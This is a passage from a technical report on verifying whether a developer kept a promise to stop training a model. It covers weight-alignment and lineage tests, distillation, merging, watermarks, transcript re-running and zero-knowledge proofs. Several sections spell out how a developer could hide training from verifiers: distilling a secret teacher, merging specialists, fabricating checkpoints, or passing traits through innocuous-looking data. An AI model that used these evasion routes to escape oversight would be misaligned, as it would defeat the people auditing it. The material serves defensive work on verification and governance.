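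A block with 11,000 hidden units has about 10³⁹⁷⁰⁰ possible orders, so trying every version is impossible. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) note in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* that finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Alignment methods approximate the answer in stages. In the method that Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, a formula based on the singular value decomposition gives the rotation that brings the two models' internal vectors closest. The method then pairs attention heads by comparing their query–key and value–output products, and hidden units by comparing their weights. The best order in one layer depends on the order in its neighbours, so the method improves the orders one layer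 at a time.

$G$ is also incomplete. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes "accidental" symmetries, which exist only for particular weights. For example, if two hidden units are identical, a developer can shift outgoing weight from one to the other without changing the output. The paper doesn't claim to list every change that preserves a model's function, and neither do Zhang and Goldstein.

### Quantities that need no search

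A verifier can avoid the search by measuring something that re-parameterization doesn't alter. Reordering and rotation leave a matrix's singular values unchanged, and a standard result, Mirsky's inequality, connects these to distance:

$$\sqrt{\sum_i(\sigma'_i-\sigma_i)^2}\;\le\;\|W'-W\|.$$

The left side compares the two lists of singular values. It is the same for every reordered or rotated version of the matrix, so it can't exceed the smallest distance among them. It therefore gives a lower bound on how far training moved the matrix, and thus on the number of updates, without requiring the matrices to be aligned.

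The bound can be close to zero even for a very large change. Ito and colleagues trained ten small networks that differed only in their random seeds and found nearly identical singular values in the hidden layers. The networks differed mainly in their singular directions, which do not affect the bound.

Rescaling and paired changes to queries and keys alter the singular values of individual matrices but not the products of the paired matrices. *SELF* (2025) uses the singular values and eigenvalues of such products in the attention layers as a fingerprint to identify a model's origin. The fingerprint is not designed to measure how much training a model received.

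An invariant also protects only against the changes its designers considered. Zhu and colleagues examined three invariants that another team proposed. Two ordinary fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B scored 0.99 to 1.0 against the original, and unrelated models scored at most 0.13. But a re-parameterized copy of Llama 2 7B, with exactly the same outputs, scored only 0.08 to 0.10. The designers hadn't allowed for certain changes involving the normalization layers.

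### A lineage test that tolerates reordering

Zhu and colleagues' second test relies on the two rows of weights, gate and up, that feed each hidden unit. The verifier runs the same text through both models and records the output of every gate row and up row. It then matches the models' hidden units twice, first by gate output and then by up output. A developer who reorders the units has to move both rows of a unit together, so the two matchings should still agree if the models are related, and should agree only by chance if they are not. As in the exact test, a rank correlation measures the agreement in each layer, and Fisher's method combines the results across layers.

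This number has no exact guarantee. Zhu and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that no output-preserving change can reorder the gate rows separately from the up rows. They also can't derive the number's distribution for unrelated models, so they measured it on 141 independent pairs. The values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should. That is good evidence that the test rarely gives moderately small values by accident, but 141 pairs are too few to measure a false-alarm rate as low as one in 10,000.

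On the two models trained on the same data from different seeds, the test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027 at four successive checkpoints. The last is rather low, but four independent tests would produce at least one value that low by chance about a tenth of the time.

Every related Llama-type pair again had a p-value of at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Re-parameterized versions of Llama 2 7B and two of its fine-tunes did too, although the exact test had detected no relationship for them, with p-values between 0.52 and 0.77.

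In a harder trial, Zhu and colleagues replaced one MLP block of Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, with a randomly initialized block and trained it for 10,000 steps to imitate the old block's outputs. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, then compared each new block with the corresponding block in Llama 2. The test gave results between 10⁻⁶¹⁴ and 10⁻³²³ in 30 layers, 10⁻¹⁷⁴ in the last layer, and about 10⁻²⁶ in the second-to-last, where the new block also imitated the old one poorly. The new blocks had inherited no weights, so the test was responding to how a block divides its work among hidden units. Imitation can evidently reproduce that division, so the test does not strictly measure descent through the weights.

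### Why a usable distance is harder to restore

A lineage test needs only enough correct matches to rule out chance, but a distance measurement needs nearly all of them. How hard it is to find that many depends on the kind of re-parameterization.

Reordered units can probably be matched back to their original positions. Zhang and Goldstein discarded the token embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B (the table that turns each token into an internal vector) and retrained the model with a different vocabulary. They then tried to match the 896 positions of the internal vector to those of the original model. They matched 110 correctly after 1.6 billion tokens of retraining, 828 after 3.3 billion, and all 896 from 4.8 billion onwards. An ordinary fine-tune should be much easier to match, because these embeddings were entirely new. Once every unit is back in its original position, alignment adds no error to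 the distance.

Rotations are continuous, so the verifier has to estimate a rotation from weights that training has also changed. Zhu and colleagues tried to undo a rotation by fitting it to a pair of matrices, but the method also "aligned" independent models. Random-matrix theory explains why, since the best rotation of one of two unrelated random square matrices raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.75. A single rotation that has to fit all the matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model has much less freedom and would raise the similarity to only about 0.04.

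Such a fit should not remove much of the change made by real training either. Rotations of a 4,096-number vector have 8.4 million degrees of freedom, which is 0.12 per cent of the number of weights. The fit would therefore remove about 0.12 per cent of a random weight delta's squared length, which shortens the delta by 0.06 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the search finds the best version, but measurements suggest it may not. Ito and colleagues found that matching the units of independently trained image classifiers reduced the distance between them by only 7 to 20 per cent. Other teams measure the loss barrier, which is the rise in error roughly halfway along a straight line between two models. A high barrier can mean that the models are poorly aligned.

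| Independently trained pair | Barrier before alignment | After matching weights | After also adjusting the alignment to lower the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2-style models (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

In the larger models, matching weights barely improved the alignment, although much better alignments existed. Theus and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the rotation, because the further adjustment left the order of heads and hidden units essentially unchanged.

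The verifier's problem is easier than these results suggest, because a descendant has a true correspondence with its checkpoint that alignment can try to recover, and independently trained models have none. The results also can't be used to set an error bar, since nobody knows the smallest possible distance between independently trained models. A direct test would take a fine-tuned model whose distance from its checkpoint is known, re-parameterize it, align it with the checkpoint, and compare the new distance with the original one.

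Rounding sets another limit. Unlike reordering, which only moves stored numbers, a rotation computes new ones, and storing them in bf16 adds an error of about 0.0015 in relative displacement. That is nearly twice the 0.0008 that the whole RL stage of Olmo 3 7B Think produced. A verifier could estimate the total rounding error and subtract it.

### Requiring the snapshot's coordinates

An agreement could require the developer to undo any re-parameterization, since it knows how it changed the weights. The developer would hand over the later model in the snapshot's coordinates (the same order, rotation and scales), and unexplained scrambling would count as a breach. The verifier would check that this version gives the same outputs as the deployed model, then measure its distance from the snapshot. Every developer, innocent or not, would want to hand over the closest version it could find, and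 none can get below $D_{\min}$.

The rule is fair only if scrambling doesn't happen by accident. Zhang and Goldstein argue that it doesn't, because moving the weights along a symmetry leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. For rotations and similar changes, SGD and Muon should therefore keep the model's coordinates fixed, apart from rounding. The argument doesn't hold for AdamW, which scales each weight's update separately, but the correspondence remained very clear in models trained with AdamW on trillions of further tokens. They also report that in almost all real cases, nobody had applied any transformation inside the attention layers.

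Developers have legitimate reasons to change weights after training. They quantize a model to run it with fewer resources, or prune it to make it smaller. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) counts half-pruned, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 among the related models that a fingerprint should recognize. Some compression methods also rotate the internal vector before compressing it.

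Quantization and pruning alter the outputs slightly, so they aren't re-parameterizations and alignment can't undo them. They can still lead to a false accusation. If the weights follow a normal distribution, setting the half with the smallest magnitudes to zero gives a relative displacement of 0.27. In the worked example, 500 updates could produce at most 0.25, so a developer that made exactly the 500 updates it declared and then pruned the model this way would appear to have lied. Pruning interferes less with identifying a model's lineage than with measuring its distance from the checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues could tell which 28 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers Meta had kept to make Llama 3.2 3B.

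The rule should therefore apply to the weights before any conversion. The developer would keep that version and the conversion program, and the verifier would run the program and compare the result with the deployed file. Storage is cheap, since a trillion parameters in bf16 take up about two terabytes. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because the verifier has to handle the developer's most valuable file. The rule doesn't help with a leaked model or a developer that refuses to cooperate. In those cases, the verifier would have to rely on weight alignment.

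The rule would need to be stricter for merging, in which a developer averages the weights of several models. A merged model's weight delta mixes the training of all its parents, so the developer would have to hand over every parent model.

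## Distillation and training done in another model

Merging brings another model's weights into the later model. Distillation brings in what another model learned without using its weights at all. The developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The simplest way is SFT on text that the teacher wrote. If the developer can also see the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn to match them by minimizing, at each position in the text,

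$$-\sum_a p_T(a)\,\log q_S(a),$$

where $p_T(a)$ and $q_S(a)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $a$. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula, with $p_T$ equal to one for the token that actually came next and zero for all others. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself and the teacher scores every token of it.

Suppose the developer who promised to stop on 1 March trains a copy of the snapshot with RL all summer. It then uses the copy as a teacher, training the original snapshot on the copy's outputs for 500 updates. The resulting September model has received exactly 500 updates since the snapshot, as the developer says. No measurement of the snapshot's and the September model's weights would contradict this account, because the long RL run changed the copy's weights, which the verifier never sees.

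### How short the student's run can be

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares RL with on-policy distillation, starting both from the same checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model. RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 55.0 to 67.6. Distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and raised the score to 74.4. The 1,800 GPU-hours do not include the teacher's own training.

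*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that one form of on-policy distillation matched RL on reasoning tasks with 7 to 10 times fewer updates. It attributes the difference to the amount of feedback, since a teacher scores every token and RL gives only one reward per attempt.

Some of these runs would fit easily within the 500 updates of the example. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), the student runs lasted 126 updates, and the selected checkpoints of three methods took 16 to 37 GPU-hours. Those figures exclude the RL that produced the teacher.

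Training the student can also use compute that barely shows in its weights. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3-8B on the outputs of several teachers. On-policy distillation took 383 GPU-hours on one set of tasks and 416 on another, while SFT took 26 and 18. Generating the student's text took up 86 to 96 per cent of each on-policy step, much as in RL. The SFT figures exclude the compute used to generate the teachers' examples.

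### A worked example

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the total compute of distillation. With the usual $2N$ operations per token for a forward pass, it becomes

$$C\approx 6N_SD_S+2N_TD_S+6N_TD_T .$$

The first term is the student's training, with $N_S$ parameters and $D_S$ tokens. The second is the teacher's forward passes over the same tokens, and the third is the teacher's own training on $D_T$ tokens. (Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count for the forward pass, which matters mainly for small models with long inputs.)

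In this example, a hidden teacher with 70 billion parameters was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and there are two possible students with 7 billion parameters each. One starts from the snapshot and trains on 10 billion tokens, in 10,000 updates of a million tokens each. The other starts from random weights and trains on 2 trillion tokens. The table shows how the total FLOP depends on what one counts.

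| Compute counted | Student from the snapshot | Student from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Student's training and teacher's predictions | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Student's training and teacher's training | 8.4 × 10²³ | 9.2 × 10²³ |
| All three | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Training the first student takes 1/200 of the compute needed to pretrain a model of its size on 2 trillion tokens, and 1/2,000 of the compute in the hidden run. Both ratios assume that the student trains on 10 billion tokens, and they scale in proportion to that number.

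For the second student, the first row equals the compute of ordinary pretraining, because a student's own training takes the same $6N$ FLOP per token. Distillation saves compute there only if the student needs fewer tokens. Busbridge and colleagues tested this by distilling randomly initialized students, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. With a teacher already available, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training at modest budgets, but ordinary training caught up when the student had enough tokens or compute. Ordinary training was always better when they included the compute for training the teacher and needed only one student.

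Distillation is an inefficient way to pretrain a single model, because training a teacher only to distil one student uses more compute in total than necessary. A developer could still use it to keep most of the compute out of the student's training history. If the developer wants the teacher for its own use anyway, distillation adds very little compute.

### With and without descent from the snapshot

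If the student starts from the snapshot, a lineage test will detect the relationship, and the methods in the earlier sections apply to the student's own training run, with their usual limits. But neither an upper nor a lower bound on the student's updates bounds how much training the teacher received.

A student that starts from fresh random weights doesn't descend from the snapshot. The tests of Zhu and colleagues classify it as independent even if the snapshot was its teacher, so a high p-value is the correct result. That result means the student inherited no weights, but it doesn't show whether the student learned from the snapshot or from a model trained further from that snapshot.

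Distance from the snapshot then doesn't measure training, but the verifier learns that someone trained a model from random weights. The model's size and a guess at its training data would give a rough estimate of how much training that run involved, but the weights don't show whether it took place before or after 1 March. A developer who had promised not to train could not clear itself by pointing out that the later model is unrelated to the snapshot. If anything, an unrelated model needs more explanation than a fine-tune, because it took a full pretraining run.

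### Merging adds training without an update

A developer can also train several copies of the snapshot separately and then combine their weights. Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, compare the common recipes, most of which build on task arithmetic:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_m(\theta_m-\theta_0).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the shared starting weights, $\theta_m$ is the weights of each specialist, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. With $k$ specialists, $\lambda=1/k$ gives their plain average. A variant called TIES first drops the small changes, then chooses one direction for each weight that changed in opposite directions across specialists.

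Averaging four specialist versions of a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions kept 52 per cent of what the specialists had gained over an ordinary fine-tune, and merging them with TIES kept 64 per cent. Training one model on all the data produced larger gains than any merge, and larger gains than the specialists.

Merging can lose much less than that. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, combined two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one trained with RL on mathematics and the other on code. Each specialist answers 256 problems, and the method keeps the good answers. It then chooses the weights of each layer so that the merged layer reproduces each specialist's output as closely as possible while that specialist reads its own answers. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

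$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_0+\Bigl(\sum_d\Delta_dG_d\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_dG_d\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

$W_0$ is the layer's weight matrix in the shared base model, $\Delta_d$ is specialist $d$'s weight delta, and $G_d$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs $x$ that the layer receives. In practice, the off-diagonal entries of $G_d$ are shrunk by a tenth. If the layer receives the same kinds of input in both specialists, the solution is the average of their weight deltas. If the inputs lie in entirely separate directions, the merged layer can reproduce both specialists exactly.

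| Model | Mean score on seven mathematics and code tests |
|---|---|
| Base model | 31.6 |
| Mathematics specialist | 59.8 |
| Code specialist | 53.6 |
| Merged model | 61.1 |

The merge took a few GPU-hours per specialist and no gradient steps. If the base model were the snapshot, the developer could truthfully say that the merged model had received no gradient updates since the snapshot, even though it included the results of two RL runs.

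A merge also changes the meaning of the lower bound on updates. In a plain average, no weight can move further than it did in the specialist where it moved most. The bound therefore still holds for the longest of the specialists' runs, if the verifier uses the highest learning rate among them. It does not hold for updates to the merged model, which received none. This argument doesn't apply to the least-squares solution, because that solution mixes the weights within a layer.

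Estimates based on a random walk would be far too low. If four specialists each move a distance $d$ in unrelated directions, their average lies only $d/2$ from the snapshot. A verifier would estimate a quarter of one run, when the developer had carried out four. Specialists that learn similar things move in partly shared directions, so the error would be smaller than this factor of 16.

### Tests for a teacher

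Because distillation works through outputs, most tests for it compare outputs. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) present the test that best suits a verifier with a snapshot. They collect answers from each candidate teacher, measure how well the suspect model predicts them, and subtract the same measurement for an earlier checkpoint of the suspect, which could be the snapshot. The true teacher should be the candidate whose answers the suspect improved most at predicting.

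In controlled trials with 19 students and four candidate teachers, the method picked the right teacher almost every time. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. In one run, the method identified the student's teacher after only 32 training examples, and the result stayed the same for the rest of the run, so the test detects distillation but does not measure how much took place.

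Deciding whether a model was distilled at all is harder than picking its teacher from a list that contains it. To detect distillation, Rawat and colleagues set a threshold on the gap between the two best candidates.

| Cases | Distillation detected, teacher on the list | Wrong teacher named, true one removed from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled students, threshold set on other students of the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
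| Controlled students, threshold set on other teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Students of DeepSeek-R1, threshold set on its other students | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The last column matters most for a pause, because a secret internal model would never be on the verifier's list. The test would then usually find nothing, but it would sometimes name a model that had no part in the training. The test also requires access to the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the test never identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher.

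Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, describe a test that gives a p-value for a particular teacher and suspect. They trained 50 small models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same questions, then checked which group the suspect resembled. The test flagged every distilled suspect and none of the independent ones. With 50 comparison models, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. The test assumes that the verifier knows the training procedure and has questions the suspect trained on. Paraphrasing the teacher's text moved the suspects closer to the independent group, but the test still flagged them all at the 5 per cent level.

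Other tests have narrower uses. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, use the student's weights to generate test inputs, then compare the student's outputs with those of each candidate teacher. With 100 inputs, they identified the teacher of small image classifiers 87 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four candidates. The method can fail when imitating the teacher makes up less than half of the student's training objective. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, compare which experts a mixture-of-experts model activates for different inputs. When they trained such models to mimic both the teacher and the students, the comparison picked the distilled student in all nine test pairs. However, each pair contained exactly one distilled model, whereas a verifier normally has a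 single suspect that may not be distilled.

#### Watermarks

A teacher model can watermark its outputs by using a secret key to steer the random choice of each token, which leaves a pattern that only someone with the key can detect. Students trained on this text pick up a faint version of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by comparing the suspected student's text with text that the teacher generates under the true key and under 999 decoy keys.

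The experiment used 1,200 distilled students for each version of the watermark. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the test detected 79 per cent of the students when the watermark had the shortest context window, one token, and 45 per cent when the window was three tokens. With the three-token window, the test did no better than chance if at most a tenth of the student's training examples carried the watermark. Once three quarters of them did, it detected more than 90 per cent of the students at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

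Later training can hide the pattern. It was still detectable after RL, but after SFT on general reasoning examples, the test flagged only 3 per cent of students at a threshold that should flag 5 per cent of models not distilled from the teacher. A different test, which uses the student's weights and the actual distillation examples, still detected 92 per cent of the students.

Watermarks are mainly useful to a company whose rivals copy its model. Anthropic, for example, has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues. A developer who distils its own secret teacher controls the watermark's key and can switch it off, unless an agreement requires the watermark and someone checks.

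#### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student through data that seem unrelated to that trait, provided that the two models share a starting point. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, could in principle reveal both a student's teacher and their shared origin. In a typical experiment, researchers tell the teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and fine-tune the student on the rest. The student sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

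A verifier could miss traits transferred from another model even with access to the training data. A developer could present a set of harmless-looking numbers as the data for its 500 updates, and the verifier would not be able to tell from reading them that they passed on those traits.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is much more fragile than that suggests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number sequences per dataset, usually with six random seeds. The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from fine-tuning, and in 13 per cent when they removed the prompt. The untrained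 model mentioned wolves in about 9 per cent.

A verifier therefore couldn't treat the absence of a teacher's quirks as evidence against distillation. Also, the traits passed on in these experiments were preferences, such as a liking for wolves, which are very different from the mathematical ability that a summer of RL might produce.

### Why the student does not reveal the teacher's compute

None of these tests estimates how much compute went into the teacher, and the scaling law of Busbridge and colleagues suggests that this would be difficult even with perfect measurements. In their experiments, the teacher's size and amount of training affected the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. A small teacher trained on a lot of data and a larger one trained on less can reach the same loss using different amounts of compute, and the law predicts equally good students from both.

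Even the teacher's loss is hard to infer from the student's. Better teachers usually produced better students up to a point, after which students got worse as their teachers improved. The same student loss can therefore come from a weak teacher or a very strong one. Some students also outperformed their teachers, so a verifier can't assume that the teacher was at least as good as the student.

If a test identifies a public model as the teacher, the verifier can look up that model's reported training compute, but a secret teacher has no reported figure.

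### Whose compute counts

People who agree on every fact in the worked example could still disagree by a factor of 2,000 about how much training happened after the snapshot. The amount depends on whether they use a narrow rule, which counts only updates to the model in question, or a broad rule, which counts all the compute that contributed to it, including the teacher's.

A verifier can partly check the narrow rule from the weights. The rule also avoids tracing a chain of teachers, each of which may have learned from an earlier one. It doesn't attribute the pretraining of someone else's open model to a developer that fine-tunes on its outputs, and it avoids counting the same compute a hundred times when one teacher has a hundred students. But the rule is very easy to get around, because a developer could train another model for as long as it liked and transfer the result in a few hundred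 updates, or in none by merging the models.

The research literature has no settled convention on whether to count the teacher's training. Busbridge and colleagues decide case by case, leaving it out if the teacher already exists or has other uses. An intermediate rule would count the teacher's predictions but not its training. The EU guidelines include synthetic data generation, which points toward this rule.

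The dispute matters less than it seems to for a promise to stop training. If the developer trained a teacher over the summer, it broke the promise whether or not it ever distilled the teacher into the September model. If it finished the teacher in February, only the student's own updates may have broken the promise, even though the September model benefits from a huge amount of compute. A pause rule could therefore count all training the developer did after the date of the hash, in any model. That would close the distillation loophole without penalizing the developer for old or borrowed teachers. To apply the rule, the verifier would need to know which models the developer trained and when, and the student's weights and outputs don't contain that information.

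## What training records add to the weights

A developer that made only 500 updates can show it by handing over its training transcript. The verifier starts from the hashed snapshot, repeats the recorded updates on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later model. If they match, 500 updates are enough to get from the snapshot to the later model. The two files alone can't provide this kind of upper bound.

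Small claims also take little compute to check. In the earlier example, with 7 billion parameters and a million tokens per update, 500 updates take 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could do that in about 15 hours, so the verifier could repeat the whole run.

Even if there is a match, the developer may have left other training from the same months out of the transcript, either on this model at a learning rate of zero or on a different model. To rule that out, the verifier needs records of what the chips did as well as records of the run.

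### What a declared learning rate adds

A log of learning rates narrows the estimate, and a developer might disclose one even if it refuses to share its data. Suppose the later model has a relative displacement of 0.011, so a typical weight of 0.02 has moved by 0.00022. If updates combine like a random walk, the squared learning rates must add up to the square of that movement.

| What the verifier knows about the learning rate | Estimated updates |
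|---|---|
| Somewhere between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ | 480 to 4.8 million |
| Constant at 10⁻⁵ | 480 |
| Falls linearly from 10⁻⁵ to zero | 1,450 |

A log with the falling rate would contradict a claim of 500 updates, because 500 updates at those rates should have moved the model by only about 0.0065.

In real training runs, the weights don't follow a random walk. In the Olmo 3 measurements, calibrating on 814 steps gave an estimate of 27,000 steps for a window of 100,814. Saved checkpoints would remove much of that error. With a checkpoint every 814 steps, the verifier could compare the weight change in each of 124 segments with the change in a calibration run of the same length as the segment. Changes that cancel out over the whole window would still show up in the individual segments.

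But the log comes from the developer, and a false one can fit the weights. The verifier therefore has to test the record itself.

### Testing a transcript segment by segment

In 2023 Shavit outlined how a government could use the weights logged by chips to test training transcripts across a whole industry. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer has to match every logged set of weights to a transcript. The inspectors then re-run parts of the transcript to check that the training produces those weights. If a developer left a month of training out of its transcripts, some chips would hold weights that it couldn't explain. Such a system could enforce rules such as limits on total training compute and on the share of steps that use RL. Shavit left open how to check a transcript efficiently.

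Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took up that problem. Their transcript divides a run into segments, with a checkpoint at the end of each. The strongest test is to train a segment again from its starting checkpoint. The result never matches exactly, because of small differences in how chips round numbers, so the verifier accepts it if the error is small relative to the distance that the segment covered:

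$$\frac{\|\hat W_i-W_i\|}{\tfrac12\left(\|\hat W_i-W_{i-1}\|+\|W_i-W_{i-1}\|\right)}<\varepsilon .$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, $\hat W_i$ is the verifier's result, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

Re-running every segment would take as much compute as the original run. To choose which ones to re-run, the verifier computes the weight change $\|W_i-W_{i-1}\|$ for every segment and looks for values that differ from their neighbours. Undeclared training adds to the weight change, so it should appear as a spike.

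To test this, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. In each trial they added undeclared data to one segment, at the beginning, middle or end of the run. They repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M, adding less data.

| Model | Data added to one segment | Spike in the weight change? | Caught by re-running the segment? |
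|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50% more of the same web text | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2 | 5% more, taken from GitHub | Yes | Yes |
| Pythia-70M | 1/32 more of the same text | In the middle of the run | Yes |

The largest addition contained as much data as 500 normal updates, and the smallest as much as about 31. The square-root rule suggests why small additions are hard to detect. If the extra data come as extra updates, 50 per cent more data lengthens a segment's movement by about 22 per cent, but about 3 per cent more (1/32) lengthens it by only 1.6 per cent.

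Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. For example, if a developer altered three of 143 segments too slightly to cause a spike, a verifier that re-ran ten segments at random would have only a 20 per cent chance of picking at least one altered segment.

Comparing neighbouring segments also fails if the developer adds data to every segment, because the weight changes all rise together and none stands out. Choi and colleagues did not test this case, but their protocol allows for it by re-running some random segments along with the suspicious ones. If every segment contains undeclared training, re-running any of them should produce weights that don't match the developer's, provided the additions change the weights by more than the tolerance.

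A developer could also hide the spike by skipping some of the declared data and training on undeclared data instead. This matters less for estimating the amount of training, because the segment still contains the declared amount. Choi and colleagues found that the skipped data can be detected because language models predict a text unusually well just after training on it. The verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data in its segment. In GPT-2, testing 1 per cent of the data was enough to detect small omissions. Together, the tests that don't involve re-running training take about 1.3 per cent of the original run's compute.

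A more ambitious developer could train for 300,000 updates and then invent a transcript of 500. The transcript must start at the checkpoint whose hash was published and end at the deployed model. If the developer jumps from one to the other in a single segment, the jump appears as a very large spike. The developer could instead spread the jump over many made-up checkpoints on a straight line between the two models, but when Choi and colleagues simulated this, those checkpoints showed no sign of having just trained on the declared data.

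The developer might also compose training examples that push the weights where it wants them. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues set the order of the examples using a hash of the whole dataset. Changing any example reshuffles all of them, so the developer can't tailor a batch to the weights at the point in training where it will be used. This defence doesn't work for RL, where the model generates its own training data during the run. Choi and colleagues also leave open whether a developer could hide extra updates by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports.

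### Making re-runs exact

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ leaves room for small amounts of undeclared training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a tolerance by training a language model so that anyone can repeat each update bit for bit.

Ordinary training doesn't repeat exactly, because computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently.

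Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every supported kind of hardware, from Nvidia's data-centre chips to Apple laptops. It also applies the same rules for rounding and for handling numbers very close to zero, and it computes each random number from a seed and a position. The training data come in one fixed order, however many chips share the work. The chips combine their gradients in a set order that a single machine can reproduce.

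At every update, the system hashed the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state, and the whole run ended in a single hash. An auditor can repeat an update on one ordinary computer and compare the hashes. Many auditors can each check a few updates, so nobody has to repeat the whole run alone. An undeclared example in one update would almost certainly change the weights and every later hash. If auditors check all the updates, they know exactly how many updates led to the final model.

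The model has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 updates, or about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP by the $6NT$ rule. The run took about a month on 48 H100 chips, roughly five times slower than with optimized software. That slowdown would be a heavy burden for a frontier developer. The developer also has to adopt the method before training starts, so it can't help with a dispute over an ordinary run.

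Even this record doesn't cover all the compute. Engineering problems split the run into seven parts, each of which restarted from a saved checkpoint and repeated some updates. Donaghy and colleagues used the repeats to confirm that the hashes agreed. The chips computed the repeated updates twice, but the final sequence of hashes includes them only once. The sequence also leaves out an earlier attempt, in which the gradients began to grow abnormally after about 116 billion tokens. Training on those tokens alone took roughly 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than a quarter of the compute of the final run. A perfect transcript therefore gives the exact amount of training that produced a model, but only a lower bound on the total training the developer did.

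### Proving a record without revealing it

A verifier usually has to see the developer's data and weights to check a transcript. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this, because it lets the verifier confirm that a statement about secret information is true without seeing the information. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced a system that proves gradient descent one update at a time, without fixing the number of updates in advance.

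Some proofs of training don't help with counting updates. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one kind that certifies only how well a checkpoint performs on inputs an auditor chose. A developer would need the same amount of compute to produce this proof after 500 updates as after 500,000, so it gives no upper bound on the number of updates.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a system that would enforce a limit on compute during pretraining. Before the run, the developer publishes hashes of the starting weights, the dataset and a description of one training step, along with a maximum number of FLOP. It then proves that one update, on examples that the verifier picks, runs as described. During the run it publishes hashes of intermediate results, and the verifier demands proofs for random steps. Each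 proof includes a running total of the compute:

$$F_t=F_{t-1}+F_{\text{step}},\qquad F_t\le F_{\max}.$$

Once the total passes the maximum, the developer can no longer produce a valid proof.

The running total counts only the steps the developer declares. To detect undeclared steps, Peigné and colleagues propose attaching recording devices to the network cables between machines. In a large run, the machines must exchange data at every update, so the recordings give an independent count of updates to compare with the declared number.

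Random checks would reveal undeclared data. If a developer trains on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, $Q$ checks catch it with probability

$$1-\alpha^{-Q}.$$

Seven checks give a 99 per cent chance of catching a developer that used twice the declared data, and 49 checks give the same chance of catching one that used 10 per cent more than it declared.

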